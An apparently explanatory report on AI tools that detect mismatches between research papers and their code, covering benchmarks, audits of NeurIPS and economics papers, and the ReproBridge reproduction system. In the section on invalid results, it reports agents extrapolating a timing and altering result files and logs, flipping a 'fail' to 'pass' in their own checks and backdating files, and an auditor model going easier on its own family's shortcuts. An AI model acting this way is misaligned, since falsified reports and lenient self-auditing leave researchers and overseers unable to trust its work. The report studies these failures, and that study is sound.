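Across both sets, GPT-5 Mini found 70.1% of code omissions, 63.8% of differences and 45.2% of paper omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro also found code omissions most often and paper omissions least often. Half of the cases from reproduction reports are paper omissions, which helps explain why each model found only 36.0% of those cases but 59.5% of the cases from GitHub.

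Baumgärtner and Gurevych attribute the pattern to the different roles of the paper and the code. A paper works like a specification. It makes a limited number of statements, and a model can look for each one in the code. To find a paper omission, the model has to start from the code, which contains many details that papers normally leave out, and decide which ones readers needed to know.

It can be difficult to decide which undocumented steps matter. For PPO, researchers had to train agents with and without such steps to find out. A detector that reported every undocumented step would include the important ones, but its list would be too long to be useful.

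### Discrepancies that nobody had recorded

To estimate precision, Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined 224 reports that had not matched a known discrepancy, from 20 papers on language processing and computer vision. They judged 94.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports correct, 85.7% of GPT-5's, and 67.0% of GPT-OSS 20B's. GPT-OSS 20B's most common error was misunderstanding the code.

They then combined the valid reports, except minor ones, with the discrepancies already in the dataset. This gave 129 discrepancies in 20 papers, more than six per paper, compared with an average of 1.3 in the original dataset. Papers in general may have fewer, because each of these 20 already had at least one confirmed discrepancy. Even so, a user who reports one discrepancy on GitHub has probably not found them all.

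Against the longer list, GPT-5 had 88.0% precision and 51.2% recall. An appendix that scores all 22 models on the same list gives GPT-5 84.1% precision and 63.6% recall, so the result depends noticeably on how the researchers match reports to discrepancies. Both recall figures are probably too high, because the list contains only discrepancies that people had reported or that one of three models, including GPT-5, had found.

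### Dude: searching from both sides

*Dude*, the detector that searches in both directions, works in six steps:

1. An agent extracts claims from the paper that the code could confirm or contradict. If a claim depends on another source, such as an earlier paper's way of splitting the data, the agent looks it up.
2. A second agent searches the repository for each claim. It marks the claim as matched, partly matched, contradicted or not found, and explains why.
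3. Two more agents review the explanations. If the second agent has read more into a claim than the paper supports, one reviewer rewrites the claim and the other compares it with the code again. They repeat this for up to two rounds.
4. Another agent searches the code for notable steps that the first search did not cover. It has a list of examples to look for, including extra loss terms, normalisation and filters on test data.
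5. A further agent discards steps that have little to do with the paper's contribution and looks for a description of the rest. Storing numbers at lower precision would matter in a paper about compressing models, for instance, but would be a trivial detail in many others.
6. A coordinating agent merges the findings and labels each discrepancy by type.

The third step prevents false alarms caused by vague wording. For example, a paper might state only that the data is normalised, without naming the method. If the second agent assumed one method and the code used another, the agent would report a conflict that the text did not support.

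The newest scores use GPT-5.5 on SciCoQA's 92 real cases. All the methods in the table had the same search tools.

| Method | Recall | Precision | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 64.1% | 93.7% | 0.79 million |
| One agent told to search in both directions | 64.1% | 86.8% | 0.85 million |
| Several agents without review or filters | 73.9% | 79.1% | 1.39 million |
| Dude | 82.6% | 96.2% | 0.96 million |

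Dude found 76 of the discrepancies and the single agent found 59. Telling one agent to search in both directions produced more false alarms and didn't improve recall. Dividing the search among several agents improved recall, but precision fell until Dude added its reviews and filters. In a test with GPT-5.4, removing the filters lowered precision from 93.7% to 74.3% and found only one more discrepancy. Dude used about 22% more tokens than the single agent.

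The precision figures leave out valid reports that are not in SciCoQA. Dude made 76 correct reports and three false ones, which gives 96.2% precision. The single agent's recall is well above the 46.7% that Baumgärtner and Gurevych reported. The newer model may not explain the whole increase, because this agent could search the repository instead of reading everything in one prompt, and a different language model judged its answers.

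Across four families of language models, Dude's advantage over a single agent was largest for paper omissions, averaging 28.5 percentage points. The list of examples in step four could fit the known cases too closely, so a test on other papers is useful. On 20 papers from ICML 2025 and ICLR 2026, Dude with GPT-5.4 made 45 valid reports and a single agent made 29. Each also made three invalid reports.

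Dude still missed what appears to be the FiLM example, in which a sigmoid in the code keeps a module's outputs between 0 and 1. The conflict is easy to overlook when reading code, but an agent that could run the module on extreme inputs would see that its outputs stay in that range. Dude also mistook a demonstration notebook for the official implementation and reported the notebook's settings as a discrepancy.

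### BioCon: matching sentences to functions

Xu and colleagues, whose bioinformatics study also examined why papers and code disagree, built a dataset called BioCon for a narrower task. A model is given one sentence from a paper and one function from a repository, and predicts whether the function implements the sentence. The dataset covers 48 Python projects and has 1,130 matching pairs, each approved by three experts.

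Xu and colleagues created BioCon's non-matching pairs by combining each sentence with five other functions. Two resemble the correct function and come from the same project, and three are chosen at random from other projects. In a real discrepancy, the right function usually exists but carries out the step differently from the paper. Performance on these artificial pairs is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would notice a real discrepancy.

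The most accurate of the five small models BioCon trained classified 89.5% of the test pairs correctly. Five-sixths of those pairs do not match, so a program that always answered "no match" would score 83.3%. The same model also had to find the right function for each sentence among all those in a project, and it ranked that function first for 43% of the sentences and in the top five for 71%. This may be BioCon's more useful result for discrepancy detection, because a detector has to find the relevant code before comparing it with the paper.

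### Rapid progress on planted errors

Newer models may do much better than these scores suggest. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how well models find errors in economics papers that evaluate public policies, using a benchmark called CRED, named after the paper's Classification of Research Errors and Defects. Early reasoning models, released about eighteen months before the study, found around 30% of the errors. The best models found five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July 2026. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

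The 99% figure applies to papers that each contain one planted error from a fixed set of categories. The 20 real papers that Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined closely had more than six discrepancies each, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall falls when a paper contains more than one error. Planted errors may also be easier to find because they change something that was previously correct and so may clash with the material around them, whereas an undocumented step may have been in the code from the beginning and be consistent with the rest of it.

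SciCoQA's synthetic cases have the same weakness, as GPT-5's scores suggest. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for mistakes in the text of AI papers, and the program's recall test has this weakness too. The researchers inserted 90 mistakes into versions of five papers and counted how many the program found, ignoring any mistakes already there.

CRED is good evidence that models are becoming much better at checking research, so an agent should not assume that SciCoQA's 46.7% still describes the best detectors. But CRED doesn't show that models now find 99% of paper–code discrepancies. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also report that the models' confidence scores are too unreliable to use in deciding when a person can skip the review.

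### What a clean report is worth

An agent that finds no discrepancies may conclude that a paper and its code agree. This conclusion is safer when the detector has high recall and when discrepancies are rare.

Suppose an agent checks 100 papers, half of which contain one important discrepancy. A detector with a recall of 46.7% would find about 23 of the 50 discrepancies and miss 27. If it raised no false alarms, it would return clean reports for those 27 papers and for the 50 that match their code, so 27 of its 77 clean reports, or 35%, would be wrong. A clean report would therefore lower the chance that a paper contains a discrepancy only from 50% to 35%.

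The table repeats the calculation for other cases. Each entry is the chance that a paper with a clean report still contains a discrepancy.

| Detector's recall | 20% of papers have a discrepancy | 50% have one | 80% have one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7% (best in SciCoQA's original test) | 12% | 35% | 68% |
| 82.6% (Dude with GPT-5.5) | 4% | 15% | 41% |
| 99% (best on CRED's single errors) | 0.2% | 1% | 4% |

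False alarms would make these figures slightly worse, because fewer of the papers that match their code would receive clean reports. The figures for paper omissions would also be worse than average if the detector is weaker at finding omissions.

If a paper contained six discrepancies, a detector that found each one independently with a probability of 46.7% would have only a 2% chance of missing them all, but it would typically find about three and miss about three. An agent might then correct the three it knew about and describe its code as faithful to the paper, which would be just as mistaken as trusting a false clean report. Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed discrepancies more serious than false alarms because a person can review and reject a false alarm but gets no warning of a missed discrepancy.

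Running the detector twice may find fewer than the roughly 72% of discrepancies that two independent attempts with a recall of 46.7% would find, because a model that dismisses a step as routine will probably do so again. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes the use of language models in economic theory, warns that an error shared by the model proposing a result and the model checking it can pass undetected. Using different models should reduce this problem. In the check of 20 papers, 23 of GPT-5's 60 valid new reports described discrepancies that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor GPT-OSS 20B reported.

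Even a perfect detector would show only that the paper and code agree, and both can contain the same flaw, as with GRPO's division by answer length. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* found a similar limit when checking results. A program that traced reported numbers to their sources caught every inconsistency, but it could not detect a result that was wrong in the same way everywhere.

A record of what the detector checked is more useful than an empty list of discrepancies. Dude's working files include the claims it extracted from the paper, the code it found for each claim, and its reasons for judging that the two match. If an agent passed on these entries with its result, another agent could see, for example, that the first had compared the loss function with the paper but never found the code that calculates the test score.

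## Audits of whole collections: NeurIPS 2025 papers and economics journals

Every paper behind SciCoQA's real cases had a confirmed discrepancy, so the benchmark can't show how common discrepancies are. Estimating that requires auditing papers without knowing in advance which ones are faulty. Two teams have used language models to do this on a large scale, one with a random sample of machine-learning papers and the other with thousands of economics articles. The first found a median of seven discrepancies per paper with code, and the second flagged 78% of articles, but neither figure measures how much of the research is wrong.

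### AuditOwl and the NeurIPS papers

Authors who submit to major machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS fill in a reproducibility checklist, but reviewers rarely have time to compare the answers with the code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built a system called AuditOwl to make that comparison, described in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*. They drew 100 empirical papers at random from the NeurIPS 2025 main track and could retrieve code for 87.

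For each of the 87 papers, a language-model agent searched the repository for evidence of the paper's claims. It recorded where each suspected conflict occurred in the paper and in the code, and for about half of the reported findings it also wrote a program to test the suspicion. The findings then went through a separate adversarial review to remove false alarms.

AuditOwl reported 609 discrepancies and graded 388 of them as high or medium severity. Most involved incomplete code or code that did not match the described method, but the system also found ordinary bugs and serious methodological problems. SciCoQA defines discrepancies more narrowly and excludes bugs unrelated to the paper's description, so its count is not comparable with AuditOwl's.

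Only 8% of the papers had code that AuditOwl could find for every result it traced. Sampling error alone puts the true share between about 4% and 15%, and AuditOwl may have missed some code. Even so, a research agent that treats the code as authoritative will often find that some results have no code.

Eleven machine-learning researchers rated 120 findings from 30 of the papers. They judged two incorrect and another ten trivial, which leaves 90% that were correct and worth reporting. By comparison, experts confirmed 83.2% of 316 mistakes reported in AI papers by the program in *To Err Is Human*, which checked the text but not the code. The ratings measure AuditOwl's precision, not its recall. The pass that removes doubtful findings probably removes some real ones too, so the 87 papers may well contain more than 609 discrepancies.

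### Testing a suspicion by running code

An executable check can show both that a conflict exists and its effect. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* (Udell, 2026) gives an example from an audit of 50 papers on mathematical optimization. One paper's proof uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance, but its code adds up absolute values. As a result, a decrease that the theory predicts becomes an increase.

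For example, suppose an algorithm moves from (5, 0) to (3, 3.5), and the proof requires it to get closer to (0, 0). The straight-line distance falls from 5 to about 4.6, but the sum of absolute values rises from 5 to 6.5. An agent could give both points to the released function and see that the distance it returns rises instead of falling. A reader could then repeat the test in seconds without studying the rest of the repository.

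Udell's agents reimplement each experiment from the paper and also rerun the released materials. Each audit takes about 40 minutes.

Not every suspicion leads to a usable test. In a study of general-purpose code, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* examined 20 programs that an auditing model had flagged but the study counted as correct. The researchers took inputs from the model's findings and compared each program's output with a reference solution's. The outputs differed for two programs and agreed for nine, though agreement on a few inputs doesn't prove a flag false. For the other nine, the findings contained no valid input to try. In a separate study of scientific code, the researchers read 20 flags on code that counted as correct under scientists' numerical tests. Some flags described real divergences between the program and its written instructions, while others came from contradictions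 within the instructions. The researchers did not establish which flags pointed to defects.

Other false alarms can be caught only with a fact from outside the repository. In October 2025, Claude Code audited a submission to a conference on AI-written research and rated it high risk. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) rightly notes that the submission contained no experimental results. But it also lists as a concern that GPT-5 and o3 do not exist in OpenAI's public interface, although OpenAI had released both months earlier. The auditing model's knowledge probably predated those releases. A verifier that looked up OpenAI's current models would have rejected the finding, but one with the same outdated knowledge might have approved it.

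### Rerunning 4,452 economics packages

Economics has a much larger collection to audit because several journals have long required authors to deposit a replication package, which contains an article's code and usually its data. For *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) downloaded all available packages for articles published since 2000 in five leading journals.

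Their workflow has a language model rerun the original calculations, compare the results with the published findings and test how sensitive they are to small changes in the data. The model tries to improve the calculations or extend the analysis only after these checks. In 308 articles, it found a mathematical reformulation that made a calculation more than ten times as efficient, often with greater accuracy. Checking before improving is a good order for any agent that builds on published work, because a more accurate calculation may not give the published number. An agent that improved the code first could not tell whether a mismatch came from the article or from its own changes.

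The workflow flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices. These are conflicts between published findings and the rerun's results, unlike most of SciCoQA's cases. A misdescribed method can go unnoticed if the numbers match, as with PhysHOI.

The 78% figure is also a share of articles, not of the numbers in them. One mismatch can be enough to flag an article, and an economics article with its appendix may contain hundreds of numbers. If each article had 200 numbers, and each number had an independent 0.75% chance of a mismatch, about 78% of articles would contain at least one mismatch, even though more than 99% of the numbers would match.

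The choice of unit matters just as much in a smaller collection. For *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (2026), an agent located the data and code behind 40 business papers. The papers' own code exactly reproduced 279 of 301 printed estimates, leaving 22 mismatches, or 7%. If those 22 came from different papers, 55% of the papers would contain a mismatch, but if they came from three papers, 7.5% would. Ten of the 22 had the same sign as the printed value and were within 10% of it, so allowing differences that small would leave 12 mismatches.

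Some of the economics flags may be mistakes by the workflow. Schwartz and colleagues use reproduction partly to check whether the model has understood the original code, so a mismatch can mean that the model misunderstood the code or that the article has a problem. They describe their results as current but unfinished. The computing is largely complete for values in the articles, but less so for values in appendices. It is safer to read 3,460 as the number of articles that need a closer look than as the number with confirmed errors.

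The sensitivity test measures how much an estimate depends on a single unit of the data. In 963 of 1,908 articles, removing one unit changed a reported estimate by more than 100%. An estimate of 2 would have to fall below 0 or rise above 4 to change that much. This is a serious weakness if the estimate supports the main conclusion, but when an estimate is near zero, a tiny change is enough, since 0.01 has to move by only slightly more than 0.01. Either way, the article and its code may agree, so an agent should list fragile results separately from discrepancies.

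### Why the rates differ so widely

Other audits of social science report much lower rates of problems. In *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, Cowen (2026) quotes a check by *The Economist* and the research-verification company Refine, which used several AI models and a human reviewer to examine 100 randomly chosen papers accepted by the top five economics journals. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) automatically reran packages from three political-science journals. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024), researchers reproduced 110 papers from leading economics and political-science journals and looked for coding errors.

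| Audit | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | Articles with a flagged discrepancy in the text or appendix | 78% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Studies with a coding error, apart from minor issues such as missing software packages | About 25% |
| Refine, quoted by Cowen | Papers with at least one grave error | 10% |
| Xu and Yang | Accessible packages that did not fully reproduce | 5.6% |

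These rates can all be correct. Refine's exercise flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, so counting issues would make the same papers look far worse than counting grave errors. Brodeur and colleagues also found that more than 85% of results were fully reproducible. If that share and the 25% with coding errors both refer to papers, at least 10% of the papers were fully reproducible despite containing a coding error.

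Xu and Yang's low failure rate depends on excluding studies whose packages they couldn't obtain. They began with 384 studies, had access to 251 packages and fully reproduced 237. That is 94.4% of the accessible packages but only 62% of the original sample. An agent that has already downloaded a package should use the 94.4% figure, and one deciding whether to attempt a rerun should use the 62% figure.

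An agent needs to know how an audit defines a "contradiction" and how many items the audit checked before it can compare the count, such as the 238 that ReproBridge reports, with those from other audits.

The number of papers an audit claims to cover can also make it sound more thorough than it was. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, examined an AI audit whose publishers announced that they had audited 50,000 papers and found 872 major errors. Most of those papers received only a shallow screening for problems such as retractions and chatbot text, and the 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers. Durrett's colleague Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, checked a few of the claims. The first on the list concerned how well a simulation matched observations. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and so not an error. A few cases aren't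 enough to estimate the false-alarm rate for the whole list, but checking them took an expert's time.

### Putting the serious findings first

Checking Refine's 42 issues at five minutes each would take a reader about three and a half hours per paper, and nine papers in ten would turn out to contain no grave error. An agent that reports every finding in the order it appears in the paper discloses the serious ones, but a busy reader may never reach them.

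Udell recommends starting an audit with the claims in the abstract and conclusions, tracing the evidence for each, and prioritizing checks that could change the conclusion. Two of the 1,105 candidate findings from the optimization audits, which experts have not yet adjudicated, show how this affects the ranking.

The first paper claims a 2.5-fold speedup, but its released timings show a 1.32-fold speedup. If the older method takes 100 seconds, the new one would take 40 seconds according to the claim but about 76 according to the timings. The new method is still faster, but it saves 24% of the time rather than 60%. If speed is the paper's main contribution, this finding belongs at the top of the report.

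In the second, a paper's results use the wrong sample count, which makes every confidence interval 41% too wide. Using half the correct count would produce this error, because an interval's width usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and √2 is about 1.41. The mistake affects more numbers than the wrong speedup does, but it makes the results look less certain than they are. Any statistically significant difference would remain significant after the correction. The finding can therefore rank lower, unless the paper concludes that two methods do not differ.

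Severity and confidence need separate grades. *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* (Cowen, 2026) describes an AI audit of 138 papers that graded the two separately. Two models audited each paper independently, then a third agent tried to refute each finding and graded those it could not refute. A problem was major if it materially changed a core number, moderate if it affected secondary results or modestly changed a core result, and minor if it was a slip in presentation or arithmetic. The agents judged 147 of 2,035 problems, or 7%, serious enough to change a headline number. Because these are the agents' own verdicts, the grading scheme is more useful than the count.

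Suppose an agent is 95% sure that an appendix contains a misprint and 30% sure that the main comparison uses the wrong test set. Sorting by confidence would put the misprint first. If the agent grades severity separately from confidence, it can put the possible test-set error at the top, mark it as uncertain and check it next.

Severity grades help less when they are broad. AuditOwl rated 64% of its findings as high or medium severity, an average of more than four per paper, so a reader who checked only those two grades would still have to check most of the list. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) uses the top grades to decide when work may continue. The researchers resolved or adjudicated five "blocker" and 41 major findings before reading the results of their analyses, which also kept the results from influencing which problems they took seriously.

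An agent can shorten its report by grouping findings that share a cause. If the authors uploaded an old version of their code, every table in the paper may differ from the code's output, but the reader mainly needs to know about the old version. The agent can list the individual mismatches under that finding as evidence.

How an agent should rank an error also depends on what it plans to do with the work. When Udell's team audited its own research, it found that a benchmark was designed for labels of −1 and +1, but some datasets used 0 and 1 or 1 and 2. The error made 10 of 66 test problems degenerate. The other 56 might still support the paper's overall conclusion, which may be enough for a reader interested only in that. But an agent that copied the benchmark would use the ten faulty problems in every later comparison, so it should grade the error by its effect on the new work as well as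 on the original paper.

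## ReproBridge: follow the paper and flag the conflict

When a paper and its code disagree, for example on the learning rate, an agent that has to run the experiment must pick one version, while an auditor can just report the conflict. In *ReproBridge*, a system that researchers at the University of Waterloo and Google described in November 2026, the agents always follow the setup stated in the paper and record the conflict for whoever uses the result next.

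ReproBridge turns a paper and its repository into a package, called a refined artifact, that another agent can run later. The package contains a repaired codebase, a setup for the software and data, scripts that launch each experiment and extract its result, and a written guide that explains the choices. Agents with separate roles build it. Before any scored run, a planner specifies the data, model, procedure and statistic for each measurement. If the paper and code conflict, the planner follows the paper and lists the corrections the code needs. A different agent then runs the experiments and may not change the plan without saying so. A reviewer in a separate session checks the plan and the results.

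Deciding before the run which learning rate to use keeps the agent from trying both and choosing whichever gives a score closer to the published one. A paper with ten such conflicts allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of settings, and some of them would probably come close to the published score by luck.

### What goes into the record

Every entry in the guide's table of ambiguities has the same fields. One entry concerns *Manifold-Aware Perturbations for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2026), in which Keegan and Ruthotto train models to generate data that must satisfy exact constraints, such as lying on the surface of a sphere.

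| Field | How the learning-rate conflict fits |
|---|---|
| Identifier and type | A1, a conflict between paper and code |
| Location | The paper's appendix on experiments; the main program, training scripts and 171 manifests in the repository |
| Gap | 10⁻⁴ in the paper, 10⁻³ in the code |
| Resolution and reason | 10⁻⁴, because the paper takes precedence |
| Sensitivity (how much the choice might change the result) | High |
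| Affected tasks | The measurements that depend on a model trained at that rate |

The guides for 36 papers contain 932 entries, or about 26 per paper. Many entries cover details that the paper left open rather than conflicts. A separate change record groups edits into those needed to make the code run, those needed to make it correct, and those made for convenience. It also lists behaviour that the agents deliberately left unchanged. A reader who thinks the code's learning rate was the right one can therefore find the choice, see which results depend on it and reverse it.

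### Separating a wrong procedure from chance

To judge whether an attempt at reproduction has succeeded, the researchers write its result as

Y = μ + D + ε

Y is the number that the attempt produces. μ is the average result of faithfully running the specified experiment many times. D is the shift caused by departing from that experiment, for instance by using another learning rate. ε is the remaining random variation, which averages to zero. If μ is an accuracy of 80%, a wrong setting lowers accuracy by one point, and random variation adds 0.4 points, then Y is 79.4%. Repeating the run averages out ε but leaves D unchanged. The published score is a single observation, so it may also differ from μ.

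Five people estimated μ for each measurement. They worked on separate servers from the same commit, with help from coding agents, and checked one another's setups against the paper before combining their results. A new result counts as compatible if it lies within

x̄ ± max( t · s · √(1 + 1/5), 0.01 · |x̄| )

Here x̄ is the mean of the five reference results and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t is about 2.78, the value from Student's t-distribution that gives a 95% interval with five observations. The 1 under the root accounts for variation in the new run, and the 1/5 accounts for uncertainty in the mean. The second term in the brackets guarantees a margin of at least 1%.

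Suppose the five people get accuracies of 79, 79.5, 80, 80.5 and 81. The mean is 80, the standard deviation is about 0.79, and the interval runs from 77.6 to 82.4. A setting that lowers accuracy by ten points would almost certainly put a new result outside the interval, but one that lowers it by a single point usually would not. Compatibility is therefore good evidence only against large errors.

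The definition of μ already contains the paper-first rule, because the "specified experiment" is the one in the paper. An agent that uses the code's conflicting setting has therefore departed from the specified experiment, even if the authors used that setting too. PianoMime's first author confirmed that the released code produced the results, so in that case μ would describe an experiment that the authors never ran.

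### Three cases

The learning-rate conflict shows how hard it can be to tell which source is right. Keegan and Ruthotto state that they used 10⁻⁴ for all tasks. If the 171 manifests in their repository list the settings of completed runs, the manifests are strong evidence that Keegan and Ruthotto trained at 10⁻³. But 60 of the paper's measurements passed the check by five people, who were supposed to follow the paper, so 10⁻⁴ apparently also gives results close to the published ones.

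Both rates might work. For most of the paper's diffusion models, the stated training settings imply more than 300,000 update steps, which may be enough for either rate to reach a similar result. The rate may matter more for the paper's other type of model, the normalizing flow, which gets only 40 passes through the data. Nobody reported comparing the two rates directly, and the record's "high" sensitivity rating is a judgement rather than a measurement. The four language models that later attempted these 60 tasks passed 54 or 55 whether they used the original code or the refined artifact.

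In the second case, the paper didn't contain the necessary setting. *HELIX* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that fills in missing values in time series. It lists the architecture chosen for each dataset but gives only the ranges searched for the batch size and learning rate. For the ETTh1 electricity data, the search covered batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32 and learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01.

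Claude Opus 5, working from the original repository, restored the architecture in the paper but kept the code's batch size of 32 and learning rate of about 0.00063. Both values lie within the published ranges, so the agent did not contradict the paper. But its error on one task was 0.153, outside the compatible range of 0.125 to 0.134.

When ReproBridge built its artifact, it searched the repository's history and found an earlier commit whose architecture matched the paper. That commit had a batch size of 8 and a learning rate of 0.000575. A later attempt with these settings got an error of 0.130 on the same task. On another task, its error fell from 0.505 to 0.412. Both results were within range. The two learning rates differ by less than 10%, so the batch size probably accounts for most of the improvement.

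This is a sensible way to use code when the paper leaves out a detail, because a commit that matches the paper in one respect is more likely than the latest commit to match it in others. The detail is still inferred, since the authors could have changed the training settings without changing the architecture.

Both of the later HELIX results (0.12986 and 0.41160) match the midpoint of their interval, which is the mean of the five people's results, to five decimal places. Independent runs with this much variation would almost never agree so exactly. Shared random seeds or a reporting error could explain the match, but either way it is weaker evidence of an independent reproduction than it looks.

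The third case is a silent bug. *Effective Model Pruning* (2025) is about removing unneeded parts of neural networks, and one of its tests uses TinyImageNet, a collection of images in 200 classes. The released code loads the images with a standard tool that labels each image by its folder name. The 10,000 validation images were all in one folder, "images", so the program gave them all the same label.

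Gemini 3.8 Flash ran this code and got a validation loss of 8.898, whereas the paper reports 2.303. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class, so a network that gave all 200 classes equal probability would have a loss of ln(200), or about 5.3. A higher loss than that suggests wrong labels more than a weak network, and an agent could have noticed this without knowing the published score.

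ReproBridge added a script that sorts the images into folders by their true labels, and a check that stops the experiment unless it finds 200 classes and 10,000 images. The loss was then 2.288. The published number probably came from a copy of the images that had already been sorted, in which case the number was right and only the release was incomplete. It seems most agents could have made the repair themselves, since the three Claude models passed all 46 tasks from this paper with the original code. For them, the artifact mainly saved the work of finding the problem again.

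### The benchmark and its results

ReproBridge started from 742 ICML 2026 spotlight papers, of which 241 had code and weren't purely theoretical. The researchers drew 50 of these at random, then excluded 14 that had missing materials, needed very large amounts of computing or depended on closed models. They took 1,463 measurements from the main tables of the remaining 36. Five people reproduced 1,029 of these measurements, which became the benchmark's tasks.

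Four language models attempted every task with the paper and the original code, and again with the paper and the refined artifact, in new sessions each time. An attempt succeeded if its result fell within the compatible range and another language model, acting as auditor, found no serious violation in how the agent had obtained it. The success rates in the table are averages over three evaluations. The last two columns give the number of compatible results that the auditor rejected in the first evaluation.

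| Model | Success, original code | Success, refined artifact | Rejected, original code | Rejected, refined artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% | 63 of 805 | 23 of 968 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% | 51 of 838 | 0 of 962 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% | 43 of 961 | 10 of 991 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% | 173 of 869 | 6 of 938 |

On average, success rose from 76.4% to 92.6%. The weaker models gained most, perhaps because the artifact supplies details that stronger models can work out without it. Building each artifact cost about $140 in model use. Later attempts cost less, but with the Claude models the savings would cover the construction cost only after 8 to 13 repetitions of the whole set.

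### Right numbers obtained by invalid means

With the original code, the auditor rejected 330 of 3,473 compatible results, or 9.5%. With refined artifacts, it rejected 39 of 3,859, or 1%. The agents could see the published scores in both conditions, so an agent that couldn't complete an experiment still knew what number to aim for.

The auditor looks for five kinds of violation: copying a value instead of measuring it, using a different measuring procedure, altering a quantity that goes into the formula, choosing which outcome to report after seeing the values, and computing the wrong statistic. One agent proposes a violation and points to the evidence in the code or logs. Another tries to refute it, and doubtful cases don't count against the result.

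One example comes from WBMM, a method for speeding up a type of neural network. An agent measured a training time of 32.5 seconds on part of the data, scaled it up to the full dataset and reported 206 seconds. It also changed the results file and the log after the program had finished. Both times fell within the task's compatible range, which covered more than a sixfold difference in speed, so comparing numbers could not have exposed the substitution. In another case the scores were genuine, but the agent had changed a "fail" to a "pass" in its own checking records and backdated some files.

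To test the auditor, two people reviewed 818 outcomes from eight papers and judged 39 of them invalid. The main auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 31 of the 39, so some invalid outcomes still count as successes. It also wrongly rejected four valid outcomes. Claude Opus 5, the second auditor, found 24 of the invalid outcomes and also wrongly rejected four valid ones.

The choice of auditor matters most when a model audits results from its own family. Among results from the original code, Claude Opus 5 rejected 119 of Gemini's, while GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 173. Opus 5 rejected only 45 from the three Claude models, while GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 157. GPT-5.6 Sol also rejected 43 of Opus 5's own results, and Opus 5 rejected none of those. Gemini's violations may have been easier to see, but one would also expect this pattern if a model accepts shortcuts that it would take itself.

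### Why the gains don't test the rule

The experiment can't show that the rise to 92.6% came from following the paper, because the two conditions differ in much more than how they resolve conflicts. A refined artifact also has working software, repaired code, missing programs written from scratch and instructions for extracting each number. For FlashOptim, a set of memory-saving training tools, the agents added 6,346 lines of code because the repository had no program for running the experiments in question.

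Agents reviewed 813 failed attempts that had become successes and estimated that about 26% did so because of clearer settings and reporting rules, the category in which the paper-first rule would matter most. The researchers treat this review as descriptive. Even in that category, many cases involve no conflict. For example, one paper didn't explain how to combine four distances into one score, so the paper-first rule couldn't help. Claude Sonnet 5 added them up and reported 60, while the refined artifact specified the average, 15.

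The researchers also removed one component of the artifact at a time and ran each version once with Claude Sonnet 5 on 287 tasks from 12 papers.

| Materials given to the agent | Success |
|---|---|
| Original code | 73.9% |
| Files left over from an earlier attempt, without a guide | 81.2% |
| Full refined artifact | 93.0% |
| Without the repaired code | 87.8% |
| Without the software and data setup | 88.5% |
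| Without the guide | 89.2% |
| Without the launch scripts | 89.9% |

Removing the guide, which contains the discrepancy records, lowered the pass rate by 3.8 percentage points, or about 11 tasks. That is not much more than the variation between evaluations. With the full artifact, the same model passed 261 of these 287 tasks in the first main evaluation and 267 in the ablation. The guide also covers hardware, installation, file paths and known pitfalls, so the loss can't be attributed specifically to removing the discrepancy records.

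Refined artifacts raised success on CORE-Bench from 62.2% to 73.3%. Because CORE-Bench takes its correct answers from the released code, this result also suggests that the paper-first rule contributes little to the gains.

The way tasks were selected makes the benchmark even less suited to testing the rule. A measurement became a task only if people who followed the paper got a result compatible with the published one. If a paper misdescribed an important step, its measurements would tend to fail this check and be excluded. The researchers set aside 183 measurements that people could run but whose results didn't match. Following the code may have worked better for some of these, but there is no count of how many.

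A direct test would need two artifacts for each paper, identical except that one follows the paper wherever it conflicts with the code and the other follows the code. It should include the 183 mismatches. Where the authors could say what they actually ran, their answers would be a better standard than the published number.

### The 238 contradictions

In a separate analysis, agents read the papers and code without running anything and recorded 238 contradictions. They first extracted each paper's requirements, then looked for the code that implemented them. A finding counted as a contradiction only if the paper made an explicit statement and the code did something else, so all 238 are differences in this report's terms. The agents separately recorded 44 code omissions, where the implementation was missing, and 11 paper omissions, where the paper left a detail open.

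Hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and training objectives were the most common subjects, with 41 contradictions each, followed by data with 40 and model architecture with 33. Another 30 concerned the evaluation procedure. Papers averaged between six and seven contradictions each, close to what SciCoQA found in a closer reading of 20 papers, though the two counts use different definitions.

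The contradictions affect 669 of the 1,029 tasks, or 65%. Yet people had obtained a result compatible with the published score on all of these tasks. Some of the conflicts must change the numbers too little to detect with the interval, and some may be mistakes by the agents.

The researchers acknowledge that no person validated the findings as a set and that nobody measured how the conflicts affect performance. Agents rated 73 of the contradictions as high severity, mostly by arguing that the effect would be large. The agents that attempted the benchmark never saw this analysis, so it can't explain their success.

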